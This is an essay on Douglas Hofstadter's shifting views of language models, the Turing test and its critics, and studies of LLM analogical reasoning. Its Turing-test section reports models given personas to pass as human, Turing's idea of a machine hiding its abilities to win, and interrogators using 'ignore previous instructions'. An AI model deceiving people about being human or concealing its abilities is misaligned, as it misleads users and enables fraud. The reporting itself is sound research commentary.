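The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks begins his column *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (13 July 2023) with Hofstadter's 2018 essay on Google Translate, which he had recently read and which had made him happy. The podcast startled him, so he phoned Hofstadter, who said ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me".

Hofstadter told Brooks that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. In the column's example, you tell Brooks that you didn't read his article, he replies that he never wanted you to, and you think of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI had not been able to find the essence of situations reliably two years earlier but now did so all the time, which made it hard to maintain that AI didn't understand. He also thought that consciousness came in degrees, rising from a bee to a dog, an infant and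 an adult, and that people would soon struggle to call such a machine "totally unconscious".

Recognizing sour grapes is a clear case of what Hofstadter had always meant by thinking. But here he was inferring thought from performance, which he had refused to do with Deep Blue. He had decided then that chess didn't need thought, and he could have decided in the same way that recognizing sour grapes doesn't need understanding. Two differences between the cases make his inference about GPT-4 more plausible, though they don't prove it. Deep Blue's designers could explain how it chose a move, while nobody could give a comparable account of how GPT-4 arrives at "sour grapes". GPT-4 could also do this sort of thing on almost any subject.

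Brooks objected that chatbots rely on human thought. He argued that people learn from experience and put part of what they learn into words, which the machine then recombines. He still believed this after the call, but "a lot less fervently" than the week before.

According to Language Log's *Is there no / any longer a reason / need to learn*, Hofstadter published another essay the same day, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, in The Atlantic. It begins with the singularity, which he calls the scariest aspect of AI. Yet he describes translation software as having no sense of humour or understanding of irony, and writes that such machines have "no inner life of their own". In his essay on GPT-4 that month, which *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) excerpts, he called language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

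These statements are only partly compatible. Hofstadter was talking to Brooks partly about the future, and a machine might have a faint consciousness without a sense of humour. But "no inner life" rules out even a faint consciousness. Most likely, he had not made up his mind. Mitchell said in an interview that language models disturbed Hofstadter and that he wasn't sure what to think.

The essay's main argument doesn't depend on the answer. A close Italian friend had died, and Hofstadter spent hours writing condolences to the family in Italian, which took him two or three times as long as English would have. He felt the words were his own. A program that understood grief perfectly would still have deprived him of that effort.

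### The letter about conscious chatbots

Hofstadter's letter on machine consciousness seems to return to his old position. A reader had sent him chatbot passages as signs that AI had become conscious, and he replied that he had received dozens of similar emails in the past year or two. They were full of talk about recursion and slogans such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening". He thought they sounded like reworked science fiction and saw nothing in them that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He warned the reader about the ELIZA effect.

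The text that Marcus printed is undated, but he introduced it as a recent letter, and Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates its publication to 9 July 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, Horgan had published an interview in which Hofstadter said that today's AI as a whole still frightened him and that a singularity was "very possible". In about 1993, Hofstadter had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine successors would count as "us". He later changed the year to 2093, and now he wondered whether to make it 2033.

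So in the summer of 2025 he believed both that machines might soon surpass us and that their talk about having a self was empty. The letter concerns only passages in which chatbots discuss their own awakening, and these are poor evidence of how a model handles a legal question or a joke.

Hofstadter sent the reader a piece, based on a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, about an imaginary system called AMT. He would take conversation like AMT's as evidence of thought and consciousness. He mentioned that the piece was in the training data of all the current models. A model could therefore imitate AMT, which weakens the piece as a test.

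Hofstadter made his most generous published remarks about the models that November, when he told Somers that their abilities would have been inconceivable even ten years earlier and that one could say they were thinking in an alien way. But he also said in The New Yorker (2025) that current research, while it "confirms a lot of my ideas," takes away from the beauty of what humanity is. He had once wanted to know the mechanisms of creativity, but now he wanted them to remain a mystery.

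His next essay on the subject, *Why Learning a Language Still Matters*, appeared in *Time* on 30 June 2026. Hofstadter (2026) grants that AI can "impressively help anyone to write and read in almost any language". Three years earlier, he had written that translation programs still often made egregious blunders. Now he was receiving emails in flawless English from Chinese readers, and he admired their command of the language until he realized that they had used AI. He compared this to doctoring a video of his intermediate salsa dancing to make him look like a professional. He wants to enjoy languages directly, not through "a creepy robotic interface". He does not say in the essay whether AI understands language or how far it is from a human mind.

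### Which claims he gave up

The table sorts his statements by the four claims in his original objection.

| Claim | Up to 2022 | June and July 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs fail on unfamiliar cases | GPT-3 babbles | Errors remain but are becoming rarer | The models' abilities are mind-boggling |
| No concepts lie behind the words | GPT-3 has none | There may be meaning, ideas and thought | Models may think in an alien way, but their talk of awakening shows no thought |
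| Machines are far from the human mind | Extremely far, he hoped in 2018 | Perhaps 5 or 20 years | A singularity is very possible, at an unknown date |
| The machine has no self | Present programs have none | GPT-4 may be a partial self, but translators have no inner life | Chatbots' claims to consciousness are empty |

Hofstadter clearly abandoned only the claim about distance. He largely stopped pressing the claim about behaviour and went back and forth on mechanism. By 2025 he was again denying that AI showed any sign of a self.

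Commentators have tended to emphasize whichever of Hofstadter's views interests them. Marcus published the letter under a headline about sentience, and someone who read nothing else might think Hofstadter had never wavered. Brooks emphasized the concessions about thought and consciousness, which convinced him only briefly. Brooks (2024), in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t*, again lists consciousness and understanding among the things AI lacks. Aaronson emphasizes ability, and writes that Hofstadter is "way too smart to deny what's happened". He thinks Hofstadter is gloomy because conversational intelligence came from a method that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* would have led people to consider far too simple. Aaronson leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with self-reference.

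Hofstadter's change of mind deserves some weight because he had defended the objection for decades and openly wished it were true. People who concede a point under those conditions have usually seen something they found hard to explain away. Anyone who cites his 2018 essay as proof that machines are far from human intelligence should mention that he no longer believes this.

Hofstadter reached his new view by watching what AI systems could do, without running controlled experiments, and a basic fact about how they work surprised him. His fear also predates language models by many years, so they can't be its only cause. His alarm in 2023 doesn't show that machines had acquired understanding, any more than his doubts in 2018 showed that they lacked it.

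## Is the Turing test still a useful benchmark?

When Hofstadter told Brooks in 2023 that AI now found the essence of situations all the time, he was inferring thought from conversation. He had defended that kind of inference in a 1981 essay about the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Language models have since passed a version of the test, though a much shallower one than Hofstadter had in mind.

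Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator guess correctly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers use today, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

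The interrogator may ask about anything, including arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A machine that added instantly and never made a mistake would be easy to identify, so it may have to hide some of its abilities to win.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this prediction about machines around the year 2000 was separate from the test's pass mark, though the two are easily confused. A machine that met the prediction would fool interrogators at least 30 percent of the time, but to pass the test it would have to fool them as often as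 the man does.

Turing admitted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage, since a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and fail for that reason. He considered this objection strong, but thought it wouldn't matter if a machine did play the game well.

### Hofstadter's defence

Hofstadter (1981) defended the Turing test in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue in which Sandy, a philosophy student, argues for the test against Chris, who studies physics, and Pat, who studies biology. Sandy may not speak for Hofstadter on every point, but Hofstadter calls himself "an unabashed pusher" of the test's validity in a postscript.

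Chris objects that the test examines only the outside of a machine. Sandy replies that physicists can't look inside an atomic nucleus either, so they fire particles at it and infer its structure from how the particles scatter. An interrogator can likewise infer what a mind is like from its answers to questions. Sandy would ask about jokes, a favourite piece of music, the meaning of a great novel and a complicated romance, and would become suspicious if the answers kept avoiding some subject. Programmers can prepare a machine for chess, but not separately for every topic that might come up. Open conversation therefore tests for the breadth that Hofstadter thought came from fluid intelligence.

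Sandy also argues that we have no better evidence about one another, since people credit each other with consciousness because they constantly observe each other from the outside, which is something like a Turing test. Pat answers that people also have similar bodies and a long shared biological history. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* similarly objects that we accept any human as a thinking being on sight and use conversation only to judge how well they think.

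That fairly describes what people do, but it doesn't help with a being that isn't human. If visitors arrived from another planet, talking to them would be an obvious way to find out whether they could think. Pat's point about biology is stronger. A shared origin is some evidence of similar inner workings, so a sentence from a machine is weaker evidence of thought than the same sentence from a person.

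Sandy admits that a machine could fool anyone in a quick or shallow test. The friends imagine versions lasting a minute, five minutes or an hour, and Sandy says the result would also depend on who the interrogator is and how deeply they are allowed to probe.

In 1983, some students at the University of Kansas showed Hofstadter how badly an expert interrogator can do. They invited him to try Nicolai, a language program that the Army had supposedly developed nearby, but three students were writing its replies. He typed questions for about an hour. Nicolai defined feet as "12.0 inches" and replied that information about arms was classified. Hofstadter attributed its better answers to stock phrases and a large collection of tricks, until it recommended *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as an excellent book about sex.

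A few days earlier, one of the students had played Nicolai for the rest of the class without trying to sound like a machine. When someone asked about the colour of the sky at night, he answered, "Dark purple with stars." The class still thought it was talking to a program, and afterwards only one student would call Nicolai intelligent.

This was the ELIZA effect in reverse. Hofstadter and the class expected a program, so they explained away real intelligence. Hofstadter had plenty of time and experience, but no human witness to compare Nicolai with. The hoax should also worry anyone who shares his doubts about AI, because if he could dismiss an hour of human conversation as mere tricks, a sceptic could make the same mistake about a machine that did understand.

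### The table and the room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without thinking. Its programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the interrogator has typed so far, and prints the next line. Its replies could be as good as anyone's, but the programmers would have done all the thinking behind them.

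Sandy replies that this kind of program would need an unimaginably large store of sentences. Even if an interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is far too low an estimate, a four-turn conversation would need a trillion entries. A computer could store that many, but a 30-turn conversation would need 10<sup>90</sup>, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

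Block's machine only has to be conceivable to show that good conversation and intelligence are different things, so Turing's test can't define intelligence. Good conversation can still be strong evidence of intelligence, because no real machine could hold a long conversation by looking up the replies. GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not store even the four-turn table. However, shorter conversations do less to rule out canned replies.

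Searle's 1980 objection also involves a machine that passes the test. He imagined sitting in a room and following a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. As the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad summarizes it, a person could always carry out the instructions of a program that passed the test in Chinese. Searle argued that if the person doesn't understand Chinese by doing so, neither does a computer.

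The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, putting the whole system inside him, and still not understand Chinese. In the coffeehouse, Sandy adapts a joke by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that also counts against Searle. In the joke, cash registers can't really calculate because they only spin their gears, and they can't really spin their gears because they only follow the laws of physics. The same reasoning would imply that people can't think, since their neurons only fire.

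Searle's story also leaves out how much work the man would have to do. If he computed GPT-3's output by hand at one multiplication a second, he would need more than 5,000 years for each word. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about what such a room could understand, though it doesn't refute Searle. His argument applies to every program, however well it performs, so no Turing test result could count for or against the argument.

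Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle* limits Searle's argument to systems that only manipulate symbols. It also discusses a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine would have to match what people do with their senses and bodies as well as what they say. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), Harnad adds a still harder level, at which the machine's internal activity must also match what scientists can observe in a brain. A chatbot that passes Turing's typed game has reached only the lowest of these levels.

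### Questions about Flugly

Robert French, one of Hofstadter's co-authors in the dispute over structure-mapping, thought the typed game was already too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do.

He illustrated the problem with a story about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets and bats fail the test.

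French imagined an interrogator who first asks a sample of people some odd questions, then asks a human and a machine the same ones. The one whose answers are closer to the average is probably the human. For example, the interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. Flugly sounds like "ugly", but also like "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a bear better than a film star. Hofstadter suggested another version, in which people rate one thing as another, such as dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. French called such questions subcognitive because the answers come from unconscious associations. He thought people pick up these associations by living with human bodies in a human culture, and that nobody could program them all into a machine.

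Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a machine could get the answers from text. His program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly" as a name for an actress, an accountant and a bear, it counted names starting with "Flu" that appeared near each of those words. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated the name 1 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the bear. This is the order French expected, but the actress's score depended on a single web page.

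French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the method on new questions. It rated "slimeballs" slightly below "kangaroos" as a description of lawyers, while 26 undergraduates rated "slimeballs" near the top. It also picked John as the best name for both a father and a mother, because the words "father" and "mother" appear in similar contexts. They added that an interrogator could expose even a better program by trying out her questions on it beforehand and keeping only those it got wrong.

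French later became less sure that a machine had to live a human life to pass the Turing test. In *Dusting off the Turing test*, French (2012) asks readers to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't separate. A computer has no hands to try this with, but French realized that somebody had probably described the result online. He thought a machine with complete records of what people see, hear and say might build associations similar enough to a person's to pass.

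Language models learn from far more text than Turney's program could search, and they don't confuse mothers' names with fathers'. Much of what French thought a machine could learn only by living is in what people have written about their lives. But text doesn't seem to supply all of it. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn about emotion largely from language, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, and found that 21 models differed greatly and consistently from people on abstract concepts.

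French's interrogator would look for this kind of difference, but ordinary judges may miss it. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports that human judges often mistook a machine's word associations for a person's, while simple statistical classifiers were better at telling them apart. The machines included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now old.

Training on human text therefore undercuts French's claim that a machine would have to live a human life to get through an ordinary conversation. His idea that a well-prepared interrogator could still identify the machine has held up better, but that interrogator needs 50 to 100 questions and the results of a poll, and most Turing tests allow for neither.

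### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies. An interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

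The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. The language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and facts about the study. In many games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The instructions added that this person doesn't have "expansive world knowledge" and doesn't try very hard to seem human.

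The table gives each program's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

| Program | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

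Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50 percent because an interrogator who can't tell the two witnesses apart has to guess, and will pick the program half the time. Interrogators who weren't paying attention would also produce a rate near 50 percent, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators correctly identified the human 77 percent of the time against ELIZA, so they were paying enough attention to tell a weak program from a person.

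GPT-4.5's rate of 73 percent, unlike a rate of 50 percent, shows that interrogators noticed a difference between it and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73 percent of the time. The result depends partly on how people in early 2025 expected a machine to write. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. If people learn to suspect terse, teenage-sounding replies, GPT-4.5 could start to lose.

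Turing's forecast corresponds to a win rate of 30 percent. Both models easily beat that when given a persona, 25 years later than he expected. Without a persona, they beat it among the Prolific participants but not among the students, who may have had more in common with the human witnesses.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing any of its weights, which suggests that much of its success came from style. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, because the program had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. They also think the models are capable partly because they are so easy to redirect. Both points are reasonable, but a person who exchanges only a few short messages has little chance to show anything except style.

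The interrogators rarely used the freedom that Hofstadter valued in the test. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Sejnowski's results suggest that a model mirrors the kind of conversation it is in, so small talk would mostly produce more small talk. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they took a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign that it was human.

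GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA on the Turing test, although GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs while ELIZA can only rearrange a user's words. Win rates on the test evidently don't measure intelligence on any consistent scale.

### Other judges and other formats

In many earlier, simpler tests, an interrogator talked to a single witness and judged whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 passed for human 54 percent of the time. But The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test* reports that real people passed for human only 67 percent of the time. To be indistinguishable from a human in a two-party test, a machine has to match the human pass rate rather than reach 50 percent, and GPT-4 was 13 points short of the human rate.

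*Who are you?* describes a much larger two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes. They identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games overall and 60 percent of games against a bot. The three-party version had been much harder for machines. Jones and Bergen mention tests in which people detected older language models more than 90 percent of the time, so the result for GPT-4.5 was a large change even if differences in procedure explain part of it.

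*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed the test in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which met the pass criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, a result near 50 percent is weak evidence that the judges couldn't tell the difference. Judges who are right 65 percent of the time in the long run could get the same result by chance.

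Machines have done worse when people can hear them. Turing had players type their answers so that their voices wouldn't influence the judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues with 73 percent accuracy. Nine AI models that judged the same material averaged 45 percent, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 percent. This suggests that voice gave people useful clues. But sounding slightly wrong is no more evidence of a failure of thought in a machine than an odd accent is in a person.

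There is little evidence on whether machines also do worse in longer conversations, though it's natural to expect this. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell real group discussions from ones written by language models, and found no significant overall effect of length, but the participants couldn't ask the speakers anything. The AI judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's research, can't ask questions either. When Pat heard in the coffeehouse that psychiatrists had used transcripts to try to identify a program that imitated a paranoid patient, Pat called their inability to ask questions "a severe handicap".

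Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for interrogators who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often, though they had no special preparation and only five minutes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for particular weaknesses. Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test, and that it would be better to ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges. The published passes come mostly from friendly conversation, so they are least informative about the kind of interrogation Hofstadter had in mind.

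### The bet for 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029. The winner's chosen charity receives $20,000. For reasons similar to French's, Kapor thought a machine without a body and human emotions would reveal that it wasn't human.

Under the rules, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. It must also seem at least as human as two of the three people, based on the judges' median ranking. None of the experiments described above comes close to meeting these terms, so none settles the bet.

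Two hours is long enough for a judge to ask questions like French's, return to an earlier subject and check whether the answers are consistent. But with only three judges, a machine that each judge had a 70 percent chance of spotting would still fool at least two of them about 22 percent of the time, though the ranking would make passing by luck less likely. A clear failure would also be hard to interpret if the judges had identified the machine by its unusual knowledge or speed.

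### What a pass is worth

Passing a five-minute Turing test shows that a program can respond sensibly to a stranger in an unscripted chat, which the programs Hofstadter criticized before 2010 couldn't do. It shows little about how well the program handles unfamiliar problems, because the interrogators seldom set any. An interrogator could test Hofstadter's claim by inventing a situation, asking for advice about it, then changing one fact and seeing whether the advice changes appropriately.

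Passing the test also reveals little about how a system produces its replies. Block's lookup table would be impractical in a long conversation, so passing a long test under hostile questioning would be good evidence that a system has some internal model of the subjects discussed. Eight short messages are much weaker evidence, and the persona's success shows how much style alone can help a system pass. Researchers can investigate the mechanism more directly by looking inside the network, as Anthropic did when it found Claude's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

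The results help gauge AI's distance from general intelligence mainly by comparison with Hofstadter's own expectations. In 1981 his character Sandy expected a long wait for anything like human-level intelligence, and seriously doubted that any program of the day could pass a five-minute test with a sophisticated interrogator. Programs have now passed five-minute tests with ordinary interrogators, closing the gap in casual written imitation. But imitation is a poor measure of how far machines are from general intelligence, because a very capable machine can fail by being too knowledgeable, while a less capable one can pass by saying little.

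The test creates the most difficulty for Hofstadter on the question of selfhood. In his 1981 coffeehouse dialogue, Sandy holds that thinking, feeling and consciousness are facets of one phenomenon, and that anything that passes would be "a genuinely conscious, thinking being". In his 2025 letter, Hofstadter called chatbots' talk of their own consciousness empty. He can hold both views if a five-minute test is too shallow to count, and Sandy's warning about quick tests supports that. But if a machine passed weeks of probing by people like him, he would have to accept that it was conscious or give up part of his 1981 defence. People who agree with Searle don't face this choice, because they never took passing the test as evidence of consciousness.

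The short typed test remains useful for measuring deception. Jones and Bergen describe it as a test of whether a program can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters for fraud and for any job that consists of brief conversations. It is nearly useless for comparing the abilities of leading models, since a model from early 2025 already won most of its games. The versions most likely to catch a current model are long interrogations by prepared experts, questions like French's with human answers for comparison, and spoken conversations. These can all detect differences that have nothing to do with intelligence.

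French later asked, in *Moving beyond the Turing test* (2012), why anyone should build computers that misspell words or add numbers incorrectly to fool people, and proposed openly accepting the machine as a partner in conversation. An interrogator who knows which witness is the machine can still ask it about jokes, novels and invented situations, and judge whether its answers fit the case rather than whether a person would have typed them.

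## Can current models make analogies as flexibly as people do?

Letter-string puzzles are tiny invented situations, and an answer can fit one well or badly. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 solved more of these puzzles than university students did. Critics suspected that GPT-3 had met similar puzzles in its training text, so they tested it with a scrambled alphabet, and its scores fell sharply. By November 2026, at least one model could solve the scrambled puzzles almost perfectly. That answers the critics' main finding, but the puzzles cover only part of what Hofstadter meant by making analogies.

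### GPT-3 against students

Webb and colleagues wrote new puzzles of the type "abcd changes to abce, so what should ijkl change to?" The change could lengthen the string, replace its last letter with the next in the alphabet or its first with the previous one, remove a repeated letter, correct a letter that was out of place, or sort the letters. In the simplest puzzles, the second string was another run of letters. In harder ones, it also differed from the first in up to three further ways. For example, llxkkxjjxiix runs backwards, has every letter doubled, and has an x after each pair. A few puzzles used words for the second string, such as "if abc changes to abd, what should 'cold cool warm' change to?"

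On average, GPT-3 solved more of the letter-string puzzles than 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its lead came mainly from the simplest puzzles. Each added difference made the puzzles harder for both GPT-3 and the students, and the types that students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too.

The researchers also invented "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of numbers with the last entry missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. They took the rules from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of shape puzzles that psychologists consider one of the best measures of fluid intelligence as they more narrowly define it. GPT-3 again beat the average of 40 students, though the best student got everything right. Because the grids were new, GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers.

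GPT-3 did worse than students at judging which of two stories was analogous to a third. Both candidates contained events similar to those in the original, but only one had the same causal relations between them. Fifteen of the 54 students made no mistakes. When the candidates had different characters and settings from the original, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a preliminary test.

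Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a very general capacity to find patterns of relations and apply them to new cases, although nobody had trained it to do so.

### A scrambled alphabet

Many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, doubted that this type of puzzle was new to GPT-3. They told it to use a made-up alphabet with the 26 letters in a random order, which began with x y l k w b f z t n and ended with p d i c s e.

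The new alphabet makes the puzzle a counterfactual task, which is a familiar problem with its conventions changed so that memorized patterns help less. Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. In the new alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, so the last letter has moved one step forward. The letters p, d, i, c and s are also consecutive, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who falls back on the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d. A very literal solver would replace the last letter with n and write p d i n.

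Hodel and West made the puzzles harder by using steps of two letters instead of one. The 121 students they tested did about as well on these as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent right on four of the six kinds of change. Its accuracy held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer contains no new letters. Before the human tests, Taylor Webb, who led the original study, had objected that the new puzzles would be much harder for people too.

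Hodel and West also argued that a comparison with people can't show whether a system reasons about new problems. Adults outscore children on such puzzles, but children can still reason about things they haven't met before. By the same argument, GPT-3's poor scores on the new alphabet don't in themselves show that it can't reason about new problems. The drop in its scores from the usual alphabet to the new one is better evidence, since a solver that understood the idea of a next letter should be able to use it in any alphabet.

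Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used many alphabets, some with only two letters out of place and some made entirely of symbols such as punctuation marks. The table shows how often solvers gave the expected answer, averaged over the alphabets tested, including the ordinary one.

| Further differences between the strings | People | GPT-4 |
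|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became stranger. The hardest puzzles are the most like Copycat's, since a solver may have to treat a group of letters as a single letter or read a string backwards. People and models both did badly on these with every alphabet, so by this scoring most people aren't very fluid either.

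Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original test with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but their paid participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the Los Angeles students had, so GPT-3's earlier lead over people depended partly on who took the test.

### Moving the blank and swapping the stories

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices by moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position. People scored 71.5 percent on the original grids and 77.1 percent on the changed ones. GPT-4's score fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent, even though it correctly identified the blank's position in all nine versions of a sample grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people's scores or GPT-4's.

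The most likely reason is that a language model learns by predicting what comes next. It can fill a blank in the last position by continuing the text, but to fill one in the middle it has to use the entries that follow. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test this explanation. The position of the blank would make little difference to a person who understood the pattern.

In one of the story problems, a mule called Julius finds some pears, suspects that they are rotten and decides to get some to check, but can't reach them. Two other stories are about a girl called Cindy. In the first, she suspects that some records are bad and decides to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the second, she wants the records, finds that they cost too much, and then tells herself that they are probably boring. The first story is the better match, because Julius also had doubts before he failed to get what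 he was after. The second is a case of sour grapes, since Cindy runs the records down only after she finds that they cost too much.

GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People were right 78 percent of the time in either order, which was lower than GPT-4's overall score of 86 percent. But the order of the answers doesn't affect which story is analogous, so GPT-4 can't have been relying only on causes and effects. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories to remove sentence-by-sentence similarities with the originals, GPT-4 dropped to 72 percent and people to 70. They gave little weight to the difference between those drops because there were only 18 stories.

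### Was it only a failure to count?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to convert letters to their positions in the new alphabet. They argued that language models are notoriously bad at counting along a list.

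To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. In one puzzle, which used a made-up alphabet, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter had moved two places, and correctly answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use a program or that positions mattered. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run programs, and much worse when it couldn't. The version that could run programs did equally well with a second made-up alphabet, so it wasn't recalling published answers.

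The level it matched was not high. Going by the errors that Webb and colleagues list, GPT-4 with the tool solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two letters. The people in their study solved 51.5 percent of the puzzles with two-letter steps. They found these much harder than the puzzles with one-letter steps, but Hodel and West's students did not.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation. To change p d i c, a solver only has to see which letter comes after c, and doesn't need to know that c is the 24th. Without any program, GPT-4 was right every time they asked it which letter came next in a scrambled alphabet. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the original puzzles to involve no arithmetic.

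The comparison is also uneven because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without the tool to give only its answer, while the version with the tool usually wrote out its reasoning step by step. Writing out the reasoning may explain part of the better score, just as it helps a model multiply 47 by 36.

Webb and colleagues were right that the program didn't solve the analogy for GPT-4. It only looked up positions, and GPT-4 had to work out which ones to compare and what to do with the result. Trouble with counting also explains why GPT-4 got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to lengthen a string with a step of two. In those nine, it hadn't used a program to measure the step. But trouble with counting doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank was in the middle of a grid or when the right story came second.

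### The same puzzles in 2026

Lewis and Mitchell had left reasoning models for later work. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five recent models the two sets of puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used. Each model attempted 600 puzzles in each set.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
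| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

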